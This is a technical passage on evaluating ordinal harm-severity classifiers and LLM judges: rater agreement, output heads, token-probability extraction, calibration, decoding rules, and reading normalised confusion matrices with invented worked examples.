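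Models can seem to outperform human raters on the items those raters dispute most. On code summaries where all three raters differed, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with each other was about zero. He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place, used the other two raters to select the disputed summaries, and found that the human had a similar lead. Selecting items because certain raters disagree on them lowers those raters' measured agreement, so anyone not used in the selection looks better by comparison.

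A grader can also beat the human agreement rate using only the source of each answer. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, Rao and Callison-Burch found that each rater matched the others' rounded average 55.4% of the time, while the automatic graders matched the human label 65.0% to 71.7% of the time. A baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched that label 68.1% of the time.

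Sometimes models write the reference labels as well. The benchmark in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses two models to grade how serious it is to leave a fact out of a clinical note. A clinician graded 20 of the facts without seeing the models' grades and agreed on 14 (70%, Wilson interval 48% to 86%). Every disagreement was by one level, but the clinician gave a lower grade to four of the seven facts that the models had called critical, and a sample of 20 is too small to estimate how common that is.

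### Model raters against human raters

Two trained raters had graded each English-language essay in Sunkavalli's audit, so the audit also gives a direct measure of human error. The table compares the typical difference between the raters with the error of the best of 11 models on four essay sets, each with its own scale.

| Essay set | Between the two raters | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
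| 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 2.74 | 2.63 |

The best model beat the human figure on only one of the four sets, and only narrowly. Much of the trouble was that the models differed in strictness. The gap between the harshest and most lenient model was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two raters' averages differed by about 1%. Correlation doesn't measure these differences. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, although the strictest graded 219 points below the most lenient.

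A model rater can be good enough to compare systems but unreliable on single items. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded factual errors from 0 to 4 in half steps. Three experts rated 519 answers, and each pair of experts had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.65 or 0.66, while pairs of model judges had 0.37. A manual audit found that 33.5% of the model judges' scores of 2.0 were too severe, against 13.7% of the experts'. Even so, the experts and the model judges produced very similar rankings of 15 models by how heavily the models' errors leaned towards the severe end (a rank correlation of 0.89).

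Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a label is correct. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded 15 bar-exam answers with an average pairwise weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for three human examiners. Without three contested answers, the two panels were about equally consistent. Models can also make the same mistakes. On every ordinal data set that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, the automatic graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

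Weighted kappa can also be high when the grades at one level are unreliable. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, used a model to grade how far chatbots gave in to a false claim planted in the conversation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). A human expert reviewed 120 of the grades, and the weighted kappa was 0.92. The expert agreed with 98% of the 1s and 97% of the 5s but changed 15 of the 19 grades of 4, moving eight up and seven down. Kappa was still high because most answers were at the two ends of the scale and most corrections were by one level, which weighted kappa barely penalises. A cutoff of "at least level 4" would misclassify 7 of those 19 answers. The expert also started from the model's grades, which probably raised the agreement.

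Skewed answers can also lower kappa, as they did for system B. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports that experts agreed 75% of the time on one set of questions about hospital records, but their kappa was only 0.34 because 72.5% of the answers were "False". It is safest to report raw agreement for each level next to any kappa.

The middle levels of a scale can fail even when raters agree. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, most on five-level scales. They fitted a Rasch model, in which the odds of choosing one level over the level below depend on how hateful the comment is, how demanding the question is, how strict the rater is, and a threshold for that step. On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one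 before. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so some levels were never the most likely answer for any comment. The models' agreement on the violence question was still 0.758. The usual fix is to merge levels until the thresholds are in order. The questionnaire's designers had already done this with human ratings, cutting the genocide question from five levels to two.

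## Turning model outputs into predictions and scores

The confusion matrices for systems A and B use hard labels. Each system first produced numbers, and someone chose a rule for converting them into a level. The same model can look better or worse under a different rule, so the evaluator has to know both the numbers and the rule.

### Three output layers

An encoder's output layer determines what kind of numbers come out. The softmax head computes one number *z*ₖ for each level *k* and converts them into class probabilities:

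*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true level. If a severe text gets a probability of 0.6 for "severe", the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 is on "moderate" or "none", so the head has to learn the order of the levels from the data.

The regression head returns one score *s*, and training minimises the squared error (*s* − *y*)², where *y* is the number of the true level. An error of two levels therefore adds four times as much to the loss as an error of one. Training moves *s* towards the average level of texts that the model represents similarly. If half of them are level 0 and half are level 2, the best output is 1, although none of them is level 1. The score can also fall outside the scale, for example at −0.2 or 3.4.

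Developers often rescale the labels before training a regression head. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) subtracts the mean of the training labels and divides by their standard deviation. With the level mix of the invented test set (mean 0.50, standard deviation 0.87), a raw output of 0 would correspond to a label of 0.50, and a raw output of 2.89 to "severe". An evaluator who forgets to undo the rescaling will misplace the thresholds.

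The cumulative head predicts the probability of reaching each cut. It combines one score with *K* − 1 thresholds:

P(*y* ≥ *k*) = σ(*s* − θₖ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Subtracting neighbouring cuts gives the class probabilities:

P(*y* = *k*) = P(*y* ≥ *k*) − P(*y* ≥ *k* + 1)

This works only if the thresholds increase. If a head gave 0.3 for "at least low" and 0.4 for "at least moderate", the probability of "low" would be −0.1. The *SafeAtlas-VL* guard model of Wang and colleagues prevents this by learning the first threshold freely and adding a positive amount for each later one. Its loss is the yes-or-no cross-entropy averaged over the cuts. Wang and colleagues also soften the training targets into a bell shape around the true level.

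On the team's own benchmark of 5,000 items, the largest version of the model chose the exact level 71.5% of the time, with an average error of 0.33 levels. It also turns the expected level into a risk score from 0 to 100. Five people compared 600 pairs of items, and they agreed with the order of the scores in 96.6% of pairs that were at least 50 points apart, but in only 34.4% of pairs less than 5 points apart. (The model underneath is a decoder, and all three heads work on either design.)

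### From one number to levels and probabilities

The simplest way to turn a regression score into a level is to round it, treating anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 3 as 3. Rounding tends to predict the levels at the ends of the scale too rarely. Suppose a text has a 20% chance of being low (1), 25% of being moderate (2) and 55% of being severe (3). The output with the lowest expected squared error is 2.35, which rounds to "moderate" even though the text is more likely than not to be severe.

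Fitted thresholds avoid this. The evaluator chooses three values *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃ on validation data, and the predicted level is the number of thresholds that the score reaches. Each threshold can be fitted separately to minimise mean absolute error, because the distance between two levels equals the number of cuts between them. For *t*₃, the evaluator tries many values and keeps the one that leaves the fewest validation texts on the wrong side of the "severe" cut. The result might be 2.1 instead of 2.5. But a natural validation sample of 200 texts would contain only about 10 severe ones, so a different sample could easily give a different *t*₃.

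Neither method gives probabilities. An ordered logit does, using the same form as the cumulative head but with the score already fixed:

P(*y* ≥ *k* | *s*) = σ(*a* · *s* − *b*ₖ)

Here *a* sets how sharply the probabilities change with the score, and each *b*ₖ sets where one cut lies. A four-level scale needs four numbers, which the evaluator fits by making the validation labels as probable as possible. For example, with *a* = 4 and *b* = (2.66, 6.00, 8.54), a score of 1.4 gives

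- P(at least low) = σ(5.6 − 2.66) = 0.95
- P(at least moderate) = σ(5.6 − 6.00) = 0.40
- P(severe) = σ(5.6 − 8.54) = 0.05

The class probabilities are therefore 0.05, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.05. The fit also gives thresholds of 0.67, 1.50 and 2.14, the values of *s* = *b*ₖ/*a* where the successive cuts reach a probability of one half.

The ordered logit assumes that one value of *a* fits every cut. In this example, raising the score by 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 at all three cuts. The ordered logit also keeps the texts in the same order, and two texts with the same score always get the same probabilities.

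### Reading probabilities from a decoder

For levels with one-token names, let *q*(*k*) be the decoder's probability for the token of level *k* at the position where the answer should begin. The rescaled class probability is

*p*ₖ = *q*(*k*) / Σⱼ *q*(*j*)

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) uses this method for ratings from 1 to 5. The model processes the prompt once and generates nothing, so there is no random variation between runs and no answer to parse. The study also records the total probability on the five digits before rescaling, since a low total is a useful warning sign. For example, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 3 the four digits have probabilities 0.02, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.01. Rescaling gives 0.10, 0.52, 0.33 and 0.05, which looks sensible, but the original probabilities total only 0.21, so the model would most likely have written something else, such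 as the start of an explanation.

Several tokens can stand for the same answer, such as "yes" with and without a leading space. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of the tokens that mean yes by the total for yes and no. It uses this graded score because the verdict alone leaves many items tied.

Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. When a rating token is missing from the list, *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) assigns it a probability of 0.00001. This hardly affects an average rating, but if "severe" is missing for most harmless texts, those texts all tie when ranked by P(severe). The study extracted ratings from longer answers by searching for the word "Score" followed by a digit, then for looser patterns, because a model that reasons first may write other digits, as in "Step 2". A manual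 check of 300 outputs found no mistakes.

A decoder may hold more information about the level than its label tokens show. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on ordered image labels such as age group and stage of eye disease. A linear layer trained on the models' internal activations was 16 to 77 percentage points more accurate than the digits the models wrote. The linear layer had learned from labelled images and the prompted models had not, so some of the gap comes from training. Still, a poor result from label tokens doesn't show that the model can't grade.

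### Labels with several tokens

Names such as "moderately harmful" take several tokens. The evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens, which means adding their logarithms, or can average the logarithms so that long names aren't at a disadvantage:

summed score = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

mean score = summed score / number of tokens

The softmax formula turns the scores of all the labels into class probabilities. Suppose "safe" is one token with a log-probability of −1.5, and "moderately harmful" is three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Summing the log-probabilities gives scores of −1.5 and −1.8, so the prediction is "safe", with a probability of 0.57. Averaging them gives −1.5 and −0.6, so the prediction is "moderately harmful", with a probability of 0.71.

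Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, applied both methods to the same models. The models classified sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions, and these labels are three to five tokens long. The table shows results for two 7-billion-parameter models with one of the prompts. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers grouped by confidence.

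| Model | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, mean | Calibration error, summed | Calibration error, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 69.1% | 69.4% | 0.270 | 0.041 |
| BioMistral | 63.2% | 63.5% | 0.117 | 0.259 |

Accuracy barely changed, but the two models swapped places on which had the more trustworthy probabilities. The same reversal occurred in all six comparisons of these models, and on two other measures of probability quality. One likely reason is that dividing by a length of three to five flattens the probabilities, which helps the overconfident Mistral Instruct but overcorrects BioMistral. Rasmussen and Qin did not recalibrate the models separately for each scoring method, so the reversal might disappear after recalibration. Their labels are also nominal, not ordinal, though the names of severity levels can differ in length just as much.

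The summed score is the model's actual distribution over the label names, while the mean is a convenient heuristic. Numeric scores can also span several tokens. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a model may write 3.8 as "3", "." and "8", so its probability for "3" combines the score 3 with everything from 3.1 to 3.9. The study instead has the model output single-token scores and calculates an in-between value from their probabilities.

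Labels that are all one token long avoid the choice, but they also need testing. When Rasmussen and Qin first used the letters A to E as labels, the model gave every sentence the same letter in five of nine set-ups.

### Sampling when there are no probabilities

If a provider returns no probabilities, the evaluator can send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, drew 20 answers per prompt, and Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, drew 16.

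Counts from 20 answers give coarse probability estimates. A level with a true probability of 0.05 is missing from the answers for 36% of texts (0.95²⁰), and the estimate for a level with a probability of 0.35 is typically off by about 0.11. This error is tolerable when estimating an average level, but too large for ranking texts by a small chance of severe harm.

The sampler also divides the model's logits by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely answer even more likely, and near 0 all 20 answers will usually agree. Only a temperature of 1 samples from the model's own probabilities.

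### Label order and example placement

A decoder's answer can also depend on the layout of the prompt. Wang and colleagues, who studied how the number of levels affects accuracy in Qwen3-8B, also asked ten newer models to rate 200 film-review sentences on five levels, with 25 worked examples in the prompt. They then changed only the layout and counted the sentences whose predicted level changed. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

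| Change to the prompt | Smallest share of changed predictions | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Number the levels from positive to negative instead of the reverse | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Reorder the worked examples | 10.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 33.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Move some or all of the examples after the sentence | 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

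The highest figure comes from moving the examples, which is a larger change than renumbering the levels. The figures in the last two rows are also higher because they count a sentence if any one of several layouts changed its prediction. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points of accuracy when all the examples came after the sentence.

Because sampling is random, running the same prompt twice at a temperature of 0.7 changed between 0% and 16% of the predictions. Reversing the numbering changed significantly more predictions than rerunning the prompt did for six of the ten models. For the other four, the effect of the numbering was too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

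Accuracy is a poor guide to whether predictions stay the same when the label order changes. When the team replaced numbers with words as labels for Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but the share of predictions that changed with label order rose by 59.5 points. Two published corrections for label bias did not reduce this share. Averaging the predictions over different layouts kept accuracy within about a point, and an evaluator can do this with any model by making extra calls. It also makes sense to run at least the reversed label order once and report how many predictions change.

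### Overconfident probabilities

Decoders often assign nearly all of the class probability to one level. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, asked four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews and sentiment from video transcripts. The highest class probability averaged 0.92 to 0.96, but their main model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the highest probability to the correct level for only 66% to 75% of the reviews and 32% of the transcripts.

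The errors also had a direction. True star ratings were higher than the main model's predictions on average, and the true sentiment was closer to neutral. A common correction trusts the model with weight β and otherwise falls back on π, the overall share of each level:

corrected probability = β × model's probability + (1 − β) × π

This correction cannot fix a directional error. Suppose a model always grades harm one level too low, and it puts all its probability on "low" for a text that is moderate. If 10% of all texts are moderate, the corrected probability of "moderate" is at most 0.10 whatever β is, which is no better than ignoring the model and using the base rate.

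CORDIAL can move probability to a neighbouring level. It replaces each level *y* that the model considers with a bell-shaped curve over the true levels *z*:

*G*(*z* | *c*) ∝ exp(−κ(*z* − *c*)²), with centre *c* = *g* · *y* + *d*

corrected probability of *z* = ρ Σᵧ *q*(*y*) *G*(*z* | *g* · *y* + *d*) + (1 − ρ) π(*z*)

The offset *d* shifts the scale up or down, the gain *g* stretches or compresses it, κ sets how narrow the curve is, and ρ sets how much to trust the model. Before these apply, a temperature softens the model's probabilities *q*. For the model that grades too low, with *d* = 0.8 and *g* = κ = ρ = 1, a "low" predicted with probability 1 becomes probabilities of 0.02, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.13, which makes "moderate" the most likely grade.

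Five parameters are few enough to estimate from a handful of labelled texts. The full method averages over many plausible parameter values and combines the result with three standard corrections. The table shows the log loss for the 7-billion-parameter model with 20 or 200 labelled texts. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true level, and lower is better.

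| Correction | Music reviews, 20 labels | Music reviews, 200 labels | Transcripts, 20 labels | Transcripts, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.339 | 1.339 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Temperature only | 0.693 | 0.544 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.982 | 0.449 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.420 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

The transcripts have seven levels, so giving each an equal probability would score 1.95, far better than the uncorrected model. Dirichlet calibration multiplies the logarithms of the class probabilities by a full matrix of weights, so it can move probability between any two levels, but needs 30 parameters for a five-level scale.

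CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 comparisons with 5 to 100 labels. Dirichlet calibration did clearly better once there were 500 to 2,000 labels, depending on the data set. Where CORDIAL outperformed a combination of the standard corrections, it improved the probabilities but left accuracy about the same, so a team that needs only hard labels would gain little from the extra step. All four models date from 2024, and newer decoders may be overconfident to a different degree.

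### Mode, median and mean

With class probabilities in hand, the evaluator still has to choose one prediction per text, and the best choice depends on the measure.

The best prediction for accuracy is the mode, the most probable level, because predicting level *j* is right with probability *p*ⱼ.

The median of the model's predicted distribution over levels minimizes expected absolute error. Raising a prediction from *j* to *j* + 1 adds one level of error if the true level is *j* or lower and removes one if it is higher, so it lowers the expected error as long as P(*y* ≥ *j* + 1) is above one half. If levels are numbered from 0, the median is the number of levels *j* for which P(*y* ≥ *j* + 1) exceeds 0.5.

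For squared error it is the mean, because the expected error of a prediction *v* splits into two parts:

E[(*y* − *v*)²] = variance of *y* + (mean of *y* − *v*)²

Only the second part depends on *v*, and it is zero when *v* is the mean. If the prediction has to be a level, the level closest to the mean is best.

These rules can give the same prediction for messages with very different class probabilities. In an invented example, one message could be either a joke between friends or a real threat, with class probabilities (0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.35), and another is an ordinary insult, with (0.05, 0.55, 0.35, 0.05). Both have a mean of 1.40 and a median of 1, but the mode is 0 for the possible threat and 1 for the insult. The table gives the expected results of each prediction for the possible threat.

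| Prediction | Chance of exact match | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.40** | 1.40 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 0.15 | **1.20** | 1.90 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.24 | **1.74** |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.60 | 4.30 |

A moderator cannot see from any of the three best predictions that this message has a 35% chance of being severe, compared with 5% for the insult. Its most probable level is "none". A perfectly trained regression head would return 1.4 for both messages, and the ordered logit from the earlier example would then give both a 5% chance of being severe. To rank messages so that severe ones can be found, the score to use is P(severe), which only class probabilities can provide. This is one reason it is hard to compare an encoder's single score fairly with a decoder's probabilities.

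### Regression-aware decoding

Ordinary decoding picks the most probable answer, so it in effect optimizes for exact matches, regardless of the evaluation measure. Lukasik and colleagues proposed regression-aware inference, or RAIL, which samples several answers and returns their mean or median. In their example, a model rates a review one star with probability 0.3, three stars with 0.3 and five stars with 0.4. The most probable rating is five stars, but the median is three.

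On 1,500 Amazon reviews, taking the median of 16 answers from Google's PaLM 2 models reduced the smallest model's mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 stars, but the largest model's only from 0.294 to 0.291. Larger models may gain less because they are more certain. If any level has more than half the probability, it is both the mode and the median, so the two rules give the same prediction.

Overconfident probabilities therefore leave these rules with little to work on, and Tomov and colleagues show what happens when calibration comes first. They had Qwen3-30B rate how similar two sentences are, and measured the mean absolute error:

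| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Most probable next token at each step | 1.19 |
| Median of 20 answers | 1.18 |
| Temperature correction, then median | 1.18 |
| Dirichlet calibration, then median | 0.67 |

The temperature correction made no difference, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding in *CORDIAL* that the errors have a direction. The gain was smaller on ratings of chatbot replies, from 0.78 to 0.72.

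Tomov and colleagues also prove that calibrating perfectly and then applying the rule for the chosen measure gives the lowest average error of any method that uses only the model's probabilities. But on the chatbot ratings, which run from 0 to 4, the calibrated predictions almost never included a 4, because the model's probabilities didn't identify those replies reliably enough. A harm filter built the same way could have a good mean absolute error without ever predicting the severe label.

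How the question is asked can affect accuracy more than the rule for turning probabilities into a predicted level. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, on a three-level scale, Jev judged the description of each level separately. Its most probable level matched the human label 64.6% of the time, and its rounded average level matched 66.7% of the time. When Jev chose among all the levels at once, the rounded average matched only 55.4% of the time.

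Later work trains the model for the decoding rule it will use. *TRACT* (2025) explains that taking the mean can still leave large errors if the model was trained with cross-entropy. Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) therefore adds the squared error of the model's mean prediction to the training loss. *TRACT* extends this to models that write out their reasoning before giving a score.

*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. If the reward depends only on whether the score is correct, two chains of reasoning that both end in a correct 5 get the same reward, even if the model is 90% sure after one and 80% sure after the other. *REAL* bases the reward on the average prediction, so the reward can differ between the two. The table gives the average correlation with reference scores over four benchmarks for versions of a 7-billion-parameter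 Mistral model.

| Training | Reading | Pearson correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief warm-up only | Generated score | 51.2 |
| Brief warm-up only | Mean | 52.1 |
| RAFT | Mean | 55.6 |
| TRACT | Mean | 63.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | Mean | 64.1 |
| REAL | Mean | 67.9 |

Switching to the mean gained less than one point, while training for it gained many more. However, when Zhang and colleagues read the mean instead of the generated score from the warm-up model, Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of items, fell from 42.6 to 39.5. REAL scored higher than TRACT on the three benchmarks that differ from its training data and slightly lower on the fourth (93.2 against 93.9).

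An added head can also outperform this kind of decoding. Su and Lease left decoders with 8 to 32 billion parameters unchanged and trained a head that repeatedly attends to the hidden states of every token before returning one score. Across six data sets on sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, its error was 19.7% lower than RAFT's and its Pearson correlation 10.2% higher. These figures include runs in which they also fine-tuned the decoder. The method needs only one pass through the text, but an evaluator who wants the probability of a severe text still has to fit an ordered logit to the score.

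## Reading a normalised confusion matrix

The confusion matrices for systems A and B hold counts, which are hard to compare across levels, because 70 errors among 700 harmless texts is a lower error rate than 30 errors among 50 severe ones. Normalising a confusion matrix means dividing each count by the total of its row, its column or the whole matrix. These three versions measure different things, so a caption should state which total was used. It should also state which side holds the true levels, because some software and papers put them in the columns.

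### Dividing by row, by column and by the grand total

Dividing each cell by its row total shows how texts of each true level are distributed across the predicted levels. The table gives these row shares for A and B as rounded percentages.

| True level (texts) | A: 0 | A: 1 | A: 2 | A: 3 | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 none (700) | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 96 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
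| 1 low (150) | 27 | 53 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 moderate (100) | 5 | 35 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 severe (50) | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 60 |

The diagonal of the normalised matrix gives the recall for each level. Model B labels more of the severe texts correctly than model A, but it labels 30% of them "none", which A never does. A filter that blocks every text labelled "moderate" or higher would stop 90% of the severe texts with A and 64% with B.

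Dividing each cell by its column total shows how far a reader can trust each label, and the diagonal then holds the precision of each level. A gave the label "severe" to 30 texts, of which 20 (67%) were severe and 10 moderate. B gave it to 50, of which 30 (60%) were severe, 10 moderate, 5 low and 5 harmless. A and B differ more on the label "none". Of the 675 texts that A marked "none", 5 (0.7%) were moderate or severe, compared with 65 of B's 825 (7.9%).

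Dividing each cell by the grand total shows which errors are most common. A's most common error is marking harmless texts "low" (6% of all texts). B's is marking low texts "none" (9%), followed by marking moderate texts "none" (5%). This version also makes it easy to compare how often each model rates texts too high or too low. A rated 110 texts too high and 110 too low, while B rated 50 too high and 170 too low.

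Dividing by the grand total can make serious errors look small, though. The 15 severe texts that B marked "none" are 30% of the severe texts but only 1.5% of all texts, so in a heat map they would be nearly invisible beside the 67% in the cell for correctly labelled harmless texts. Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2021) point out that this gets worse as a model improves, because more items move onto the diagonal. *Neo*, their tool for exploring confusion matrices, built at Apple, can leave the diagonal out of the colour scale and marks empty cells differently from cells with a few items.

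### When severe texts become rarer

Row shares do not depend on how common each level is, but column shares do. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the share of texts of true level *i* that receive the label *j*, and πᵢ is the share of all texts that have true level *i*, then

P(true level *i* | label *j*) = πᵢ *r*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ πₖ *r*ₖⱼ

The next table applies this formula to the label "severe", keeping the row shares of A and B fixed. The first line uses a level-balanced sample and the second uses the invented test set. In the third, severe texts are 1% of the total and the other levels keep their relative proportions.

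| Severe texts among all texts | Severe texts found by A | Severe texts found by B | A's "severe" labels that are right | B's "severe" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 81% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% | 67% | 60% |
| 1% | 40% | 60% | 28% | 22% |

On the balanced sample, the two systems' "severe" labels look equally reliable, and A's advantage appears only when severe texts are rarer. B's precision then falls further because B labels a few harmless and low texts "severe", and those texts make up a larger share of the sample. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a yes-or-no classifier that always finds 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives. Its precision falls from 0.889 when half of the items are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is.

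Row-normalised matrices from two test sets can be compared even if the sets contain different proportions of each level, as long as the texts within each level are of the same kind. Column-normalised matrices can be compared only if the proportions are also the same. *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes row normalisation as an estimate of the matrix that a balanced test set would give.

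That estimate is only as reliable as the row with the fewest texts. One more correct label changes the harmless row's percentage by 0.14 points and the severe row's by 2. In a natural sample of 1,000 texts with ten severe ones, A's 40% would be 4 texts, and two lucky guesses would bring it level with B. A heat map that shows both rows in the same shade hides this difference in row size, so each cell should show its count beside its percentage, as in "40% (20)". A row total also lets the reader calculate a confidence interval. Column percentages need counts too, since A's 67% is based on 30 labels.

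Erbani and colleagues also propose normalising rows and columns together. The method divides by row totals, then by column totals, and repeats until every row and column sums to 1. This removes the effects of rare levels and of a system's overuse of a label. For B, it cuts the share of moderate texts marked "none" from 50% to about 8%, and the share of severe texts marked "none" from 30% to about 5%. Once B's overuse of "none" is removed, B confuses neighbouring levels more than distant ones, so its main fault is probably that it assigns "none" too often.

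The result is useful for diagnosis, but it does not show what users would experience, since B still marks 15 of 50 severe texts "none". It also magnifies small cells, raising the 5 harmless texts that B marked "moderate" from 0.7% of their row to about 8%.

### A key to error patterns

Many faults produce a recognisable pattern in a row-normalised matrix. The five matrices below are invented examples for a four-level scale, and each cell gives a percentage of its row.

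Adjacent blur puts the errors in the cells next to the diagonal, in both directions.

| True level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

System A comes closest to this shape, with 200 of its 220 errors one level off. Blur can come from the model or from vague definitions of the levels. A second matrix, with one human rater in the rows and another in the columns, helps to distinguish the two causes. If the two raters confuse the same neighbouring levels as often as the model does, a better model may not help. Some of the practitioners Görtler and colleagues surveyed already use confusion matrices to compare labelling teams.

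A constant offset moves the cells with the largest values to a line beside the diagonal. Here the system rates nearly every text one level too high, but texts that belong in the top level stay there because there is no higher level.

| True level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When a matrix is shifted off the diagonal, the cause is often that the people who labelled the training data were stricter or more lenient than those who labelled the test data. *Ordinal Regression for Difficulty Estimation of StepMania Levels* (Franks, Dinkelman and colleagues, 2023) studied a dancing game whose players write their own step sequences and rate how hard they are. When a model was trained on one author's ratings and tested on another's, the matrix was shifted by up to one level. On one author's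 sequences, models trained on that author's other work had an average error of 0.26 levels, compared with 0.40 for models trained on other authors' work. Both kinds of model still put about 99.5% of pairs in the right order. Such a shift doesn't change the ranking, so moving the thresholds can correct most of it.

A lenient grader's ratings pile up in a similar way at the top of the scale. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with language models, reports matrices for 100 test items in which the grader's ratings on four-level criteria clustered at the highest level. The grader was also lenient in a yes-or-no check of factual accuracy, where it accepted 11 of the 28 wrong answers. This leniency is hard to see from accuracy alone, because the grader also accepted 70 of the 72 correct answers and so agreed with the reference on 87 of the 100 items.

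Compression toward the middle pulls low texts up and high texts down, which leaves the outer columns nearly empty.

| True level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

When a model compresses its predictions toward the middle of the scale, the average prediction can still be exactly right because the errors at the two ends cancel out. Regression heads trained on squared error, whose outputs are then rounded, tend to compress in this way, as do many prompted models.

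A level that the system never uses leaves an empty column, in this case for level 1.

| True level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

If the system never predicts a level, column normalisation divides zero by zero for that level. It is better to leave the column blank, because printing 0% makes it look as if the system's predictions of that level were always wrong.

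Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025), in *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, fine-tuned the encoder BERT to predict which school grade, from 3 to 9, a science question was written for. Grade 6 had about 100 questions and grade 8 about 1,400, and all six training methods rarely or never predicted grade 6, even though Thuy and colleagues had cut the two most common grades to 500 training questions each. One method predicted only grades 3 and 9 and was 15.6% accurate, barely better than random guessing at 14.4%. Four of the others tended to predict grade 4 for grade 3 questions and grade 8 for grade 9 questions. Only the ordered logit, which learns how wide each level is, captured both ends of the scale.

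Jumps from one end to the other fill the far corners of the matrix.

| True level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 70 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 65 |

System B's matrix jumps to 30% in one corner, where the model marked severe texts "none". Gradual uncertainty about severity rarely produces this pattern, so the evaluator should read the texts in that cell. They may share a feature that the model misses, such as a threat in polite language, or the code that extracts the label may be wrong.

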